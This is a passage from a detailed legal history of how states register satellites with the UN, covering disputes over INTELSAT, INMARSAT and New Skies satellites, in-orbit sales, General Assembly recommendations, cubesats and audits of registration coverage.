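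The United States appears to read Article VII as making an intergovernmental organisation solely responsible for registering its own satellites. But Article VII applies the Convention's duties only to an organisation that has declared its acceptance, and INTELSAT had not. Without a declaration, Articles I and II still apply, and under them a state is a launching State if the rocket leaves from its territory, whoever owns the satellite. The United States was therefore a launching State for the 15 American launches. It had also registered earlier INTELSAT satellites without any declaration from the organisation, and it now registers those of INTELSAT's private successor. Its omission of the 28 in between is hard to justify on any consistent reading.

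INTELSAT may not have been able to accept the Convention, because most of its members would first have had to be parties. The Convention had some 39 parties and INTELSAT had over a hundred members, so parties could not have been a majority. Di Pippo lists this condition among the causes of missing registrations. The condition partly excuses INTELSAT's members for not securing a declaration. It also makes the American reading less attractive, because that reading would place the whole duty on a body that had no means of taking it on.

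France was a launching State for the 13 Ariane launches under the same territorial test. In its 2004 reply, France said that it registers the rocket's parts and its own national satellites, while launch contracts leave the registration of foreign satellites to the state with jurisdiction over the customer. This arrangement works when the customer is, for example, a Japanese company. For INTELSAT's satellites, France named the United States as the responsible state, but the United States did not accept that responsibility.

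Other organisations avoided the problem. ESA accepted the Convention in January 1979 and opened its own register, in which, by agreement, it entered satellites belonging to EUTELSAT, a European telecommunications organisation. France later agreed to register EUTELSAT's satellites until EUTELSAT could do so itself. Article II would have allowed a similar agreement for INTELSAT.

INMARSAT, which provided satellite communications for ships from its headquarters in London, launched nine satellites between 1990 and 1998 that also went unregistered. In 1999 it became a British company, and the British government licensed it to operate eight of them. On 9 September 2002 Britain sent the Secretary-General a data sheet for each of the eight, with a letter published as the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2002). In the letter, Britain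 stated that it was neither their launching State nor their State of registry.

The data sheets give the owner's name and address, the designator, all four orbital figures and the general function. This covers most of what Article IV requires, though the article doesn't require the owner's name. Britain cited Article IV as a basis for the letter, although the article applies only to a State of registry and Britain was denying that it was one. Britain has since reported changes to INMARSAT satellites under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty instead.

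Britain gave no legal argument in the letter. It seems to have held that INMARSAT, not its host country, procured the launches, so any duty to register lay with INMARSAT under Article VII and did not pass to Britain when the business became a British company. Jakhu and colleagues reply that the new company should count as having "procured" the satellites from the old organisation. This argument is weak because the Convention refers to procuring a *launch*, and these satellites were already in orbit. Earlier practice supports a better objection. *Complications* says that the host state used to register an organisation's satellites until the organisation had a registry, as the United States had done for INTELSAT. But this practice did not clearly create a legal duty, and Britain's denial is easier to defend than the American omission, since Britain did not launch the satellites.

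If Britain is right, the only possible launching States are the United States, Russia and France, which supplied the rockets. None of them has claimed the satellites. Britain licenses and supervises the satellites but says it is not their State of registry, and the three States that could register them have no connection with the operator.

### Cosmos 954 and the search for an owner

Many of the countries that wanted a registration treaty hoped it would help them identify any space object that fell on their territory. An early test came on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor aboard, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

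The satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched on 18 September 1977, was on the register. The Soviet Union did not ratify the Convention until 1978, so it reported the satellite under resolution 1721 B. The UN document carrying the report is dated 22 November, about two months after the launch and two months before the crash. Canada cited this document in its claim for compensation, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

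But tracking had already shown which satellite was coming down. American analysts at the air defence headquarters in Colorado had followed it, according to Time's *Cosmos 954*, and diplomatic contacts about its falling orbit began in mid-December. American intelligence also knew what kind of satellite it was. The CIA's *Cosmos 954* (1978) describes a nuclear-powered radar satellite for watching the oceans, which worked with another launched two days earlier. The orbital figures on the register do not give a satellite's position, so they could not have replaced this work.

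Canada relied on the debris itself and on Soviet admissions to prove where it came from. Searchers found Cyrillic lettering on one fragment. A Soviet delegate confirmed the debris's origin in a COPUOS subcommittee on 14 February, and the Soviet embassy in Ottawa made further admissions in May. Canada most urgently needed information about the reactor. It asked the Soviet ambassador about it on the day of the crash but received written details only in March and May. Article IV would not have required the Soviet Union to report the reactor in advance.

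The UN entry gave Canada a formal Soviet acknowledgement of the launch, made before anyone had a reason to deny it. The Soviet Union never disputed ownership, so the entry was never tested as evidence. Canada claimed just over C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in a settlement that does not mention liability.

The Soviet Union reported later re-entries much faster. On 7 February 1983 its mission informed the UN that Cosmos 1402 had ceased to exist earlier that day, and the UN published the letter two days later. In October 1988 it reported the end of Cosmos 1900 within five days. Perek took these cases as proof that the Convention could work quickly in an emergency. Both letters came after the re-entry, too late to warn anyone, but they show that a government could report to the UN within days when it wanted to. The usual delay of several months was due more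 to routine than to any practical obstacle.

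## 1996 to 2007: satellites sold in orbit and the General Assembly's recommendations

When INMARSAT became a British company, Britain became responsible for supervising satellites that it said it could not register. An ordinary sale of a satellite in orbit can leave the buyer's government in the same position, and such sales began in the mid-1990s.

A satellite may work for fifteen years, and its owner can sell it at any point. But only a launching State can be the State of registry, and the launch determines which states those are. The Registration Convention provides no way for a state to join or leave that group later. Space lawyers sum this up as "once a launching State, always a launching State".

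Control of a satellite can also pass from one country to another without anyone selling the satellite. *Report of the Symposium* (Moro Aguilar, 2012) summarises a meeting of space lawyers in Vienna in March 2012, where speakers mentioned lenders that hold satellites as security, foreign takeovers of satellite companies, and the privatisation of international organisations. A lease can have the same effect.

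### One satellite, three states

Suppose a company in state A builds an Earth-observation satellite and pays a company in state B to launch it from B's territory. Two years later, the first company sells the satellite, still working in orbit, to a company in state C. State C had no part in the launch. All three states are parties to the space treaties.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
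| Who may register the satellite | A or B, by agreement (normally A) | Still only A or B |
| Who supervises the operator | A | C |
| Who has jurisdiction and control | A, as State of registry | A, while the satellite stays on its registry |
| Who is liable for damage | A and B | Still A and B |

The table assumes that when a company buys a launch, its state has procured that launch, which Article I leaves open.

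After the sale, the satellite is still on A's registry, but C has replaced A as supervisor of the company that flies it. C cannot register the satellite. A and B remain liable however many times it is resold. If it falls on a house twenty years later, the victim's government can claim the full amount from either of them without showing fault. The Liability Convention lets a launching State that has paid seek a contribution from the other participants in the launch, but C was not a participant, so A would need a separate agreement to recover anything from C.

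The victim of a collision in orbit may have no good claim under the Liability Convention. A launching State is liable for damage in space only if it was at fault, or if "persons for whom it is responsible" were. If the new operator's carelessness caused the collision, launching States A and B could each argue that they were not responsible for that operator, and State C could argue that it was not a launching State. The victim could still invoke C's responsibility under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but the Liability Convention's rules on claims and compensation would not apply.

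A might want to take the satellite off its registry once the sale is complete. That would end A's jurisdiction under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty but not its liability. Unless B then registered the satellite, no state would have a clear claim to jurisdiction. Armel Kerrest, a French space lawyer, told the Vienna meeting that French and Belgian law restricted transfers to other states because the original launching State stays liable.

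These problems mostly disappear if the buyer is in A or B. Mildred Trögeler of the European Space Policy Institute pointed out at the same meeting that the treaties can accommodate a sale within one launching State or from one launching State to another. The registration problem arises only when the buyer is in a state that is not a launching State.

### The Hong Kong satellites and BSB-1A

Britain's return of Hong Kong to China led to a transfer of registration between two launching States. Britain had registered the satellites of Hong Kong companies, and China was also a launching State for them. Britain told the UN that on 1 July 1997, the day of the handover, it had "ceased to be the State of registry" of AsiaSat 1, Apstar 1 and Apstar 1A, and it asked the Secretary-General to amend the UN register. China registered the three satellites in a similarly worded notice.

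Article II allowed this because both were launching States. Britain gave up only its role as State of registry. It did not say that it had stopped being a launching State, and under the usual reading of the treaties it could not give up that status.

Accounts differ on which satellites were transferred. Jakhu and colleagues quote the three names from the British notice, but speakers at the Vienna meeting named AsiaSat 1 and AsiaSat 2, and one of them dated the transfer to 1999. Britain had registered AsiaSat 2, which appears with Apstar 1 in the Permanent Mission of the United Kingdom's *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration* (1996). AsiaSat 3 was never entered in the register, which Jakhu and colleagues attribute to the transition between the two countries.

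The sale of BSB-1A was a harder case, because the buyer's state had played no part in the launch. British Satellite Broadcasting had the satellite launched from Cape Canaveral in 1989, which made the United States a launching State and, on the usual view of private launches, Britain as well. In 1996 a Swedish company bought it in orbit and renamed it Sirius 1. Sweden then listed it among the satellites on its national register in *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration* (1999), which its Permanent Mission sent to the UN. According to Trögeler, the satellite was still on the British registry as BSB-1A in 2012, as well as on the Swedish one as Sirius 1.

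The double entry broke the rule of one State of registry per satellite. It was also misleading, because a reader who found the British entry would have had no reason to contact Sweden, whose company was operating the satellite.

Jakhu and colleagues suggest that Sweden's entry could be lawful because a state may voluntarily become a launching State, provided other states do not successfully contest it. They assume that Sweden did this. Victims of an accident would then have another state to claim from. But Setsuko Aoki, a Japanese space lawyer, told the Vienna meeting that no international rule recognises a state as a launching State if it was not involved in the launch. It is also unclear whether Sweden accepted liability for the satellite by listing it on its register. Even if it had, Britain would still have needed to withdraw its own entry.

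Coverage and registration lag do not reveal this kind of problem. BSB-1A counts as registered in any survey, even though one of its entries names the wrong operator. Among satellites launched up to the end of 2014, Jakhu and colleagues attribute only 13 missing registrations to the Hong Kong transition, failed deliveries, the New Skies purchases and confusion over cross-border ownership. One of the 13 was SES-3, launched in 2011, which neither the United Kingdom nor the United States registered. A British subsidiary of the satellite company SES owned it at launch, and an American subsidiary took it over once it was working.

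### The Dutch refusal to register NSS-6 and NSS-7

In 2002 the French company Arianespace launched two communications satellites from French territory, NSS-7 in April and NSS-6 in December. The American company Lockheed Martin built both for the Dutch company New Skies Satellites and handed them over once they were in orbit. UNOOSA's online index listed both as unregistered satellites "for Netherlands".

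The Dutch government objected to this description in the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003). It said it was neither a launching State nor the State of registry, because New Skies had received the satellites only after people outside Dutch jurisdiction and control had launched them and put them in position. On this view, it had no duty to send the UN the information that Article IV requires. But it accepted that, since the transfer, it bore international responsibility for the satellites' operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and had jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII.

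The wording of Article I gives this position some support. It refers to procuring a *launching*, and according to EJIL Blog's *Lost in Space*, a post by a critic of the Dutch view, Lockheed Martin signed the launch contracts with Arianespace. New Skies had agreed to take satellites already in orbit. Such terms can affect registration. In 2001 an Ariane rocket put BSAT-2b, a satellite meant for a Japanese customer, into the wrong orbit. Because the contract was for delivery in orbit, the satellite remained the property of its American manufacturer, and Japan never had a satellite to register.

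A government in the Dutch position could also argue that a purchase by a company is not a purchase by its state. The EJIL post describes the law on this point as unsettled. The Netherlands did not make that argument in 2003. It emphasized who had jurisdiction over the people involved, which suggests that it would have accepted responsibility for a launch carried out by a Dutch company.

Critics reply that "procures" is a broad word, and that a company ordering a satellite for delivery in orbit is in substance also ordering a launch, whoever signs the launch contract. Jakhu and colleagues go further, saying that New Skies procured the launches as well as the satellites. They add that it described the satellites as its own in press releases when they were launched. They argue that the delivery terms do not matter, because otherwise any satellite company could keep its government from becoming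 a launching State by having the manufacturer arrange the launch. The manufacturer's government would then be left liable for a satellite never meant for its own country's use.

The EJIL post also treats the Dutch acceptance of responsibility under Article VI as evidence that the Netherlands should register the satellites. This argument is weaker, because the Netherlands accepted responsibility for operating the satellites after delivery, which it could do without having procured their launch. The Dutch reliance on Article VIII is harder to explain, because jurisdiction under that article depends on registration, and the Netherlands denied in the same letter that it was the State of registry. It might answer that Article VIII does not require the registering state to be a launching State, so a satellite could be on a national registry under the Outer Space Treaty without being registered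 under the Convention.

The critics have the better case overall. New Skies had ordered NSS-6 and NSS-7 before launch, whereas the INMARSAT satellites and BSB-1A were already in orbit when their new owners acquired them. Still, the Dutch refusal doesn't excuse the other governments. France was a launching State because the rockets left from its territory, and the United States probably was one through Lockheed Martin. If the Netherlands was not a launching State, Article II required the other two to decide which would register the satellites, and neither did.

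The Netherlands later entered the satellites on its national registry and reported this to the UN under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. The Permanent Mission of the Netherlands' *Note verbale dated 2011/04/21* (2011) reported that another New Skies satellite, NSS-703, formerly Intelsat 703, had moved. The Permanent Mission's *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles* (2024) reported that NSS-7 had gone out of service on 25 January 2024 and into a disposal orbit above the geostationary ring. The notice gives the satellite's name, designator, launch date, former position, function and operator, and has the entry "No" under "United Nations registered".

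A UN document therefore identifies the operator of NSS-7, but the satellite had no State of registry under the Convention throughout its working life of more than 21 years. Aoki observed that the Netherlands and Britain each keep a separate list for satellites whose operator is based in the country but whose launch, in the government's view, no national entity procured. She thought the practice might become a customary rule if other countries followed it. More states would then report satellites while denying that they were launching States.

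### Reviewing the "launching State": resolution 59/115

COPUOS had begun to look at these questions before the Dutch letter. A working group of its Legal Subcommittee reviewed the concept of the launching State from 2000 to 2002. This work led in March 2003 to a draft resolution, *Application of the Legal Concept of the "Launching State"* (2003), which Germany submitted for itself and eight other countries. They included France, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all had direct experience of the problem.

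The Assembly adopted a later version without a vote on 10 December 2004 as resolution 59/115, *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* (2004). Schrogl, who had chaired the working group, notes in *The UN General Assembly Resolution* (2005) that it was the first Assembly resolution devoted to space law since 1996.

The UN General Assembly's committee report *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2004) recommends that states consider passing laws to authorise and supervise private space activities, and making agreements on liability for joint launches. On sales in orbit, it recommends only that COPUOS invite states to describe their practices voluntarily, and that states then consider making those practices more alike.

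The resolution therefore left the definition of launching State unchanged. Under its preamble, nothing in it is an authoritative interpretation of the Registration Convention or the Liability Convention, or a proposal to amend them. That probably helped it pass without a vote, since no government had to give up its own reading of "procures". Its main practical advice, on national laws, could still help with sales, because a government that licenses its satellite companies can make them ask permission before they sell a satellite.

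### Resolution 62/101 and the model form

The Legal Subcommittee then turned to registration practice. Between 2004 and 2007, another working group collected reports from states, identified common practices and drafted recommendations. Commercial satellites were a large part of the registration problem. Lala (2008), in *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations*, found that about 15 per cent of the geostationary satellites launched by the end of 2007 were unregistered. Most of these belonged to commercial operators or states outside the Convention.

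The outcome was resolution 62/101, *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 17 December 2007. It has the same disclaimer about interpretation and amendment. It recommends that states consider using each object's international designator, giving launch dates in Coordinated Universal Time, and stating orbits in kilometres, minutes and degrees, which would make entries easier to compare. It also recommends that they consider saying more about a satellite's function than the Convention requires, and reporting its geostationary position, the end of its working life, its re-entry and any move to a disposal orbit.

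Under the resolution, if the launching states in a joint launch have not agreed in advance which of them will register an object, the state whose territory or facility was used should contact the others. States should also encourage their launch companies to tell customers to raise registration with the right government. Each satellite on a shared rocket should be registered separately, on the registry of the state responsible for its operation under Article VI.

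That last recommendation does not clearly settle the case of NSS-6 and NSS-7, even though the Netherlands had accepted responsibility for their operation. Under the resolution, states should also make such entries "in accordance with international law", including the space treaties, so a government that denies being a launching State can argue that the recommendation does not apply to it. The recommendation is more useful where several states accept that they are launching States and need a way to choose between them.

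The recommendations on satellites already in orbit refer to a "change in supervision" rather than a change of ownership. This is sensible because a satellite can get a new owner while the old operator keeps flying it, or be leased to a new operator without changing owners. After a change in supervision, the State of registry "could" report the date, the new owner or operator, and any new orbital position or function, in cooperation with the state now responsible under Article VI. If the satellite has no State of registry, the responsible state could send the information itself. This last provision closely fits the Dutch case, and it lets a government supply the information without conceding that it should have registered the satellite.

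In the example of A, B and C, the UN register could now show that A had registered the satellite and when a company in C had taken it over. Anyone with a question about the satellite would know to contact C. But C would still not be the State of registry, and A and B would still be liable. The resolution does not explain whether A should keep its entry, or what happens if A removes it and C cannot replace it. States also do not have to report the change, because the resolution is only a recommendation and its wording is that they "could" do so.

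The Assembly also asked UNOOSA to prepare the model registration form, whose Part C gave governments a standard way to report a change of supervision. Before this, a government reporting a sale had to write its own letter, as Britain and China had done in 1997.

States were slow to adopt the new format at first. According to a paper that COPUOS (2015) circulated to its members, the move to fuller notices was largely "held in suspense", partly because nobody had worked out a mechanism for putting the Assembly's recommendations into practice. By 2023, more than two-thirds of the participants in UNOOSA's survey that had registered objects used the form, and some had translated it for their national registries. Nearly two-thirds had named the owner or operator in their latest submission. These figures come only from governments that chose to take part in the survey, so practice elsewhere may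 be worse. They also concern new registrations, so they are little evidence of how often states fill in Part C after a sale.

### Proposals to let the buyer's state register

Resolution 62/101 made sales easier to report, but lawyers kept looking for a way to make the buyer's state the State of registry. Kerrest proposed that for each sale, the two governments specify in an agreement whether the registration would move with the ownership. If the registration was to move, the General Assembly would pass a resolution asking the Secretary-General and UNOOSA to accept the change for that satellite. This would give other countries a chance to object, but requiring an Assembly resolution for every sale would be slow for a commercial market.

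Bittencourt Neto (2012), in *Regulatory Options for Dealing with the Transfer of Ownership*, preferred a general rule under which any state that acquires a satellite in orbit counts as a launching State. The original launching States would remain liable, and the new one would become liable alongside them. He compared three ways to introduce the rule:

- The acquiring state could make a public declaration to UNOOSA. This would work immediately and bind that state, but without a standard wording, declarations could lead to disputes over what each state had accepted.
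- A new treaty would be clearest and would bind all its parties, but he doubted that enough governments would support one, and reopening the subject might unsettle other parts of space law.
- A General Assembly resolution would not be binding, but it could set out a procedure, and consistent practice might eventually turn it into customary law.

He chose the resolution as the most realistic option. In the example, his rule would give C the right to register the satellite and would give victims a third state to claim from. It would help A less, because A would remain liable and still have a reason to restrict the sale. A government that refuses to register satellites to avoid liability could also ignore a non-binding resolution. A declaration might be enough where the acquiring state is willing, and he suggested that a state could send it to UNOOSA as additional information under resolution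 62/101.

Bittencourt Neto also cites Hörl and Hermida's *Change of Ownership, Change of Registry* (2003) for the idea that a launching State could, by special agreement, transfer the rights and duties of registration to a state that was not a launching State. Such an agreement could settle who pays whom, but under general treaty law it could not remove a third country's right to claim against the original launching States.

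The EJIL post proposes a default rule for the launch itself. The state that provides the territory or facility would be the State of registry unless another launching State agreed to take its place. The post predicts that the duty to arrange registration would mostly be passed on through contracts. France would not want to register foreign satellites, so it would make Arianespace require its customers to arrange registration. Lockheed Martin would pass that requirement on to New Skies, which would need a promise from the Dutch government before signing. The rule would probably have put NSS-6 and NSS-7 on the register, but it would not have helped with BSB-1A, which Britain had registered properly before the sale.

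Easier transfers could also carry a risk. Frans von der Dunk, another speaker in Vienna, warned that satellite companies might base themselves wherever regulation was lightest, much as shipowners register ships under "flags of convenience". The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and he suggested a similar rule for space, requiring a state to exercise effective control over the satellites it registered. He wanted states to agree on this before any of them began to profit from lax registration.

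### How states handle sales now

No general rule on sales has emerged, and the replies to UNOOSA's 2023 survey show that governments follow different national laws. Some had agreed with the seller's state to register the satellite themselves, and then notified the UN. Others said they would remove a satellite from their registry when a company sold it abroad. Still others would not register a satellite that one of their companies had bought, because their legislation, like the Convention, requires the State of registry to be a launching State. They expected the seller's state to keep the registration.

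Each practice is defensible by itself, but the last two together can leave a satellite with no State of registry, even if it was properly registered at launch. This happens if the seller's state deletes its entry and the buyer's state refuses to make one. One government guards against this by requiring the seller to obtain permission, for which the seller must provide a letter from the foreign buyer promising that the buyer's state will register the satellite and notify the Secretary-General. The buyer can keep that promise only if it persuades its government, but the requirement at least brings up the issue before the sale.

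Another government learned of a transfer too late because the companies involved had not told the State of registry what they intended. The two sides were still discussing what to do when UNOOSA carried out the survey. Several participants thought that a company should need a licence to sell a satellite, just as it needs one to launch. Some governments already require a minister's approval. A licensing authority that does not ask about later sales may not learn of one until the operator stops answering its letters or a foreign government contacts it.

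Governments also disagree about whether a change of ownership or a change of control is the one that matters. One official told UNOOSA that "the ownership of the space object is not relevant under our national law" and that only effective control counts. On that view, a company could sell a satellite abroad and keep operating it without any change of registry. Some states track such satellites in supplementary registries, where the seller's country can list a satellite even after it has left the main registry.

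Sales may become more common. Some officials reported that new space companies have business plans that depend on transferring operations in orbit, and a few governments now consider a possible transfer when they issue the original licence. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues (2024) advise states to register satellites whose activities they are responsible for, and to allow commercial satellite operators into their markets only if the relevant launching State has registered the operators' satellites. An operator that bought a satellite in orbit would then depend on the seller's government to keep the satellite on its register, and would have a commercial reason to settle the registration before paying.

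## 2008 to 2018: small satellites and the first full audit of the register

A *cubesat* is a small satellite built from one or more standard 10-centimetre cubes. The first flew in 2003, and *The First One Hundred CubeSats* (Swartwout, 2013) counted 112 cubesat missions by the end of 2012, from nearly 80 organisations in 24 countries. University groups led nearly three-quarters of the cubesats launched in 2008, according to the US National Academies, but companies and government agencies soon took up the design. Swartwout (2017) counted 679 missions up to 2017.

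Swartwout regards the P-POD, the container that holds cubesats on the rocket, as the real innovation. It let a team develop and test its satellite almost independently of the rocket, which saved time and money. At a symposium for COPUOS delegates in 2014, Abe Bonnema of the Dutch satellite builder ISIS said that a very small satellite could be ready in 12 to 18 months, and that building it, launching it and operating it for a year could cost less than €1 million. Boullé (2014) notes in *Report of Symposium* that such satellites usually launch as secondary payloads on a larger mission or are released from the International Space Station.

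The Registration Convention applies equally to a one-kilogram satellite and a six-tonne one. Lulu Makapela, of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, told the symposium that teams often had too little time for the legal procedures, and she urged regulators to decide faster. The Legal Subcommittee then asked UNOOSA to set out the rules for small satellites on its website. UNOOSA's *Guidance on Space Object Registration and Frequency Management* (2015), written with the ITU, attributes many lapses to inexperience or unfamiliarity with the rules. It advises developers to consider their legal duties while still defining the project.

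A government without a space law may not know that one of its universities has a satellite in orbit. The launching company's government is unlikely to register it either, because states that provide launches do not generally register foreign customers' satellites. Some of the smallest satellites are especially easy to overlook because they travel inside larger ones. Italy's UniSat-5 and UniSat-6 carried cubesats and even smaller "pocket cubes", according to the *Report of the UNCOPUOS IISL-ECSL Symposium* (2016).

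Inexperienced states sometimes registered their satellites promptly. BRITE-Austria, a 6.8-kilogram satellite from Graz University of Technology, was one reason Austria passed a space law in 2011, more than a year before the launch. Austria reported the satellite to the UN within eleven weeks of launch, faster than many governments with decades of experience.

Registration works poorly for short-lived satellites, even when everyone knows the rules. Many cubesats fly so low that the thin upper atmosphere slows them, and some burn up within months. Jakhu and colleagues found that the latest available American report was dated seven months after the last launch it covered. A satellite may no longer exist by the time such a report arrives, so an official may see little point in registering it. At the end of 2016, Di Pippo put coverage at 96 per cent for payloads that had re-entered from Earth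 orbit and 88 per cent for those still in space. The 96 per cent covers every re-entry since 1957, so it is a poor guide to how states treated cubesats.

National law can also exempt a satellite from registration for being too small. *Real-Time Challenges for the Registration Regime*, a 2018 conference paper by Exarchou, Vastaroucha and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which students launch a satellite the size of a credit card that their country's space law exempts from registration. Three months later it hits another country's mapping satellite. The students' government could argue that their satellite was not a space object, or that the "soonest practicable" time for reporting it had not passed. The paper proposes making registration a minimum standard of care, so that a failure to register would count as fault.

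That would help a victim who has to prove fault for damage in orbit, but it would not have prevented this collision. The mapping company in the example could have steered clear if it had known the card's orbit. However, the figures that Article IV requires do not give an object's position. The government could therefore reply that an entry in the UN register would have made no difference.

The number of unregistered payloads rose sharply during these years. By Di Pippo's count, no more than 14 of the payloads launched in any year from 1957 to 2010 remained unregistered, compared with over 60 of those launched in 2014 (27 per cent) and 145 of those launched in 2015 (66 per cent). By then, more than 70 states and intergovernmental organisations had operated objects in space, and about a quarter of them had registered nothing. She attributed the increase partly to newcomers and cheap satellites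 and partly to delays in registration, but the effects of the two causes cannot be separated using annual totals.

### An independent list of payloads

Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell tried to make that separation in an audit published in 2018. They combined the US military's tracking catalogue with published information and astronomical observations of satellites to list every payload they could identify from October 1957 to December 2014, without relying on what governments had told the UN. They then looked for each payload in the UN filings. Perek and McDowell had made similar comparisons before, but the new audit also assigned a probable reason to almost every long-standing gap.

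Jakhu and colleagues found that states had registered 6,728 of 7,113 payloads, or 94.6 per cent, by July 2017. Of the 385 missing payloads, 59 dated from 2014, and they treated these as late. They classed the other 326 as long unregistered and published the full list, with a reason code for each payload, so that others could challenge individual cases.

The result depends heavily on the choice of cut-off date:

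| Payloads launched | Number | Registrations counted up to | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2014 | 7,113 | July 2017 | 94.6% |
| To April 2016 | 7,413 | April 2016 | 91% |
| To April 2016 | 7,413 | July 2017 | 92% |
| In 2015 | 226 | July 2017 | 35% |
| In 2016 | 221 | July 2017 | 15% |
| In 2017, to date | 151 | July 2017 | 0% |
| To end of 2016 | 7,575 | December 2017 | 93.8% |

Jakhu and colleagues ended their main count with launches at the end of 2014 so that states had had at least two and a half years to register every satellite in it. Extending the cut-off to April 2016 adds 300 payloads, of which states had registered only 84 by July 2017, and lowers total coverage from 94.6 to 92 per cent.

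The low figures for 2015 to 2017 mostly reflect a backlog, not a collapse in compliance. Jakhu and colleagues warned that UNOOSA's public pages held too few documents for a useful analysis of those years. In a note added in December 2017, just before publication, they reported that UNOOSA had put up-to-date American, Russian and Chinese data into its database. By then states had registered 7,106 of 7,575 payloads, and only 60 of the 469 unregistered ones were from 2016. The share of 2016 payloads registered had therefore risen from 15 per cent to nearly three-quarters in about five months.

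Exarchou and colleagues examined an even newer group, the 209 objects launched in 2018 by the time of their study, and found that states had registered, or were in the process of registering, 19 per cent of them. The United States accounted for 43 per cent of the objects and had registered no launches since June 2017. China had registered 31 per cent of its own. These figures indicate how quickly the two countries reported, but they are a poor guide to how many of the 209 objects would eventually be registered. The paper notes that coverage was much higher for earlier years, since states tend to register their objects within about two years.

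Growth in launches makes the problem worse. If *f* is the share of all payloads launched in the past year, *c*₁ is coverage of older payloads and *c*₂ is coverage of the new ones, then

total coverage = (1 − *f*) × *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Coverage can fall when recent launches make up more of the total, even if states register objects as quickly as before. If states eventually register 95 per cent of payloads but only 10 per cent within the year of launch, coverage is about 92 per cent when the past year's launches make up 3 per cent of the total, roughly their share in 2016. It falls to about 82 per cent when they make up 15 per cent. A fairer comparison would give each year's launches the same time to reach the register, for example two years.

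UNOOSA's running total on its website put registration coverage at about 88 per cent in July 2025 and about 85 per cent in February 2026. The website doesn't give a launch cut-off for these figures, so it is unclear whether states were registering a smaller share of their satellites or launching more of them.

### Why hundreds of payloads were missing

Jakhu and colleagues grouped the payloads missing from the register into seven categories. *Unregistered Satellites*, an updated table accompanying the audit, applies the same categories to launches through 2016.

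| Probable reason | Launched to end of 2014 | Launched to end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| State judged the object out of scope | 71 | 87 |
| Deliberate omission | 17 | 20 |
| Accidental omission | 71 | 140 |
| Dispute or confusion over who should register | 51 | 76 |
| State had not begun registering | 55 | 66 |
| Irregular reporting, no known reason | 22 | 17 |
| Slow reporting | 36 | 63 |
| Total | 323 | 469 |

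The first column adds up to 323, but the audit's text gives 326. Jakhu and colleagues do not explain the difference of three. One may come from the INTELSAT and INMARSAT satellites, which number 37 in the text and 36 in the table.

Of the 71 payloads that states judged out of scope, 32 were early American satellites that had re-entered before the General Assembly adopted resolution 1721 B. Nobody had asked the United States to report these, though the Soviet Union later registered its own early satellites. The other 39 were instrument packages or subsatellites that their governments did not treat as full payloads.

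Accidental omissions often came in batches. Reporting launches together saves work, but one mistake can leave a whole month's launches off the register. Eleven Soviet satellites from July and August 1970 were missing, probably because a single document was lost or never sent. The United States left out eight payloads launched in September 2013, and ESA left out all six of its payloads from 2011 and 2012. These three lapses account for 25 of the 71 accidental omissions. The other 46 include eight deep-space objects, six satellites that failed soon after launch and six small Chinese satellites.

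INTELSAT and INMARSAT account for most of the 51 disputes. The others show how a satellite can go unregistered even when each government involved reports carefully on its own hardware. American filings list most of the country's orbiting rocket stages but do not mention foreign satellites on the same launch. Russian filings mention foreign satellites in footnotes, which other states do not generally regard as registration. France launched Protostar 1 in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a company based in Bermuda, and no state registered it. The updated table adds 14 of the European Union's Galileo navigation satellites. ESA acted as their technical agent, but neither ESA nor anyone else had registered them.

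Of the 55 payloads from states that had not yet begun registering, 22 belonged to states that later did. The other 33 belonged to twelve countries and territories that had never registered anything, including Vietnam, Singapore, Switzerland, Iran and Taiwan. Taiwan has no UN mission through which to file, so better training or simpler forms would not help it.

The last two groups belong to states that had registered satellites before. Italy had left out seven, the Netherlands four, and Canada and Denmark three each, with no pattern that the researchers could explain. The slow reporters included the United States, with 13 payloads, and Israel, which had 12 and had last filed in 1995.

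Only 17 omissions looked deliberate. Eight were Soviet. Six of these were planetary probes that never got beyond Earth orbit, which the government did not acknowledge, and two were weapons tests from 1966. Another six were Shanghai-built payloads that China had left out of a retrospective filing. The other three were secret or military satellites, two American and one Chinese. The count of 17 understates concealment, because the audit treats a military satellite as registered even if its entry misdescribes its purpose.

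### How reliable the explanations are

The researchers inferred the reasons from launch records and filing patterns, which may not show whether a state forgot to register a satellite or deliberately withheld it. They report no explanations from governments, and McDowell calls the reasons "suspected" in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*.

Changes between the two tables show how uncertain some of the labels are. The first table lists 13 American payloads under slow reporting. The second has no such entry, and the number of American launches from 2013 listed as forgotten rises by exactly 13, from 8 to 21. These are very probably the same satellites, which no longer looked merely late once the United States had filed newer data without them.

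The rise in accidental omissions from 71 to 140 is therefore weak evidence that governments were becoming more careless. Besides such relabelling, the second table includes satellites launched within the previous year or so, some of which governments may not have registered yet. The clearest real change is in small Chinese satellites, which rose from 6 to 31.

The total of 94.6 per cent is much more certain than the reasons given for the missing registrations. It depends on what counts as a payload, and McDowell's choices are debatable. For example, he includes inert capsules of human ashes. But *Complications* lists only 52 special cases among about 6,500 satellites, and leaving out all 71 payloads that governments judged out of scope would have raised the audit's coverage only to 95.5 per cent. Di Pippo's separate figures for 2014 and 2015 are also close to the audit's, although both sets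 of figures rely partly on American tracking data.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The audit assigns 114 of the 326 missing payloads to the United States, 34 to China and 27 to Russia and the Soviet Union, on the assumption that the owner's state should have registered them. That is the usual practice, but the Convention requires only that one of the launching States register each object. The American figure also includes the 32 satellites that had come down before the UN asked for reports.

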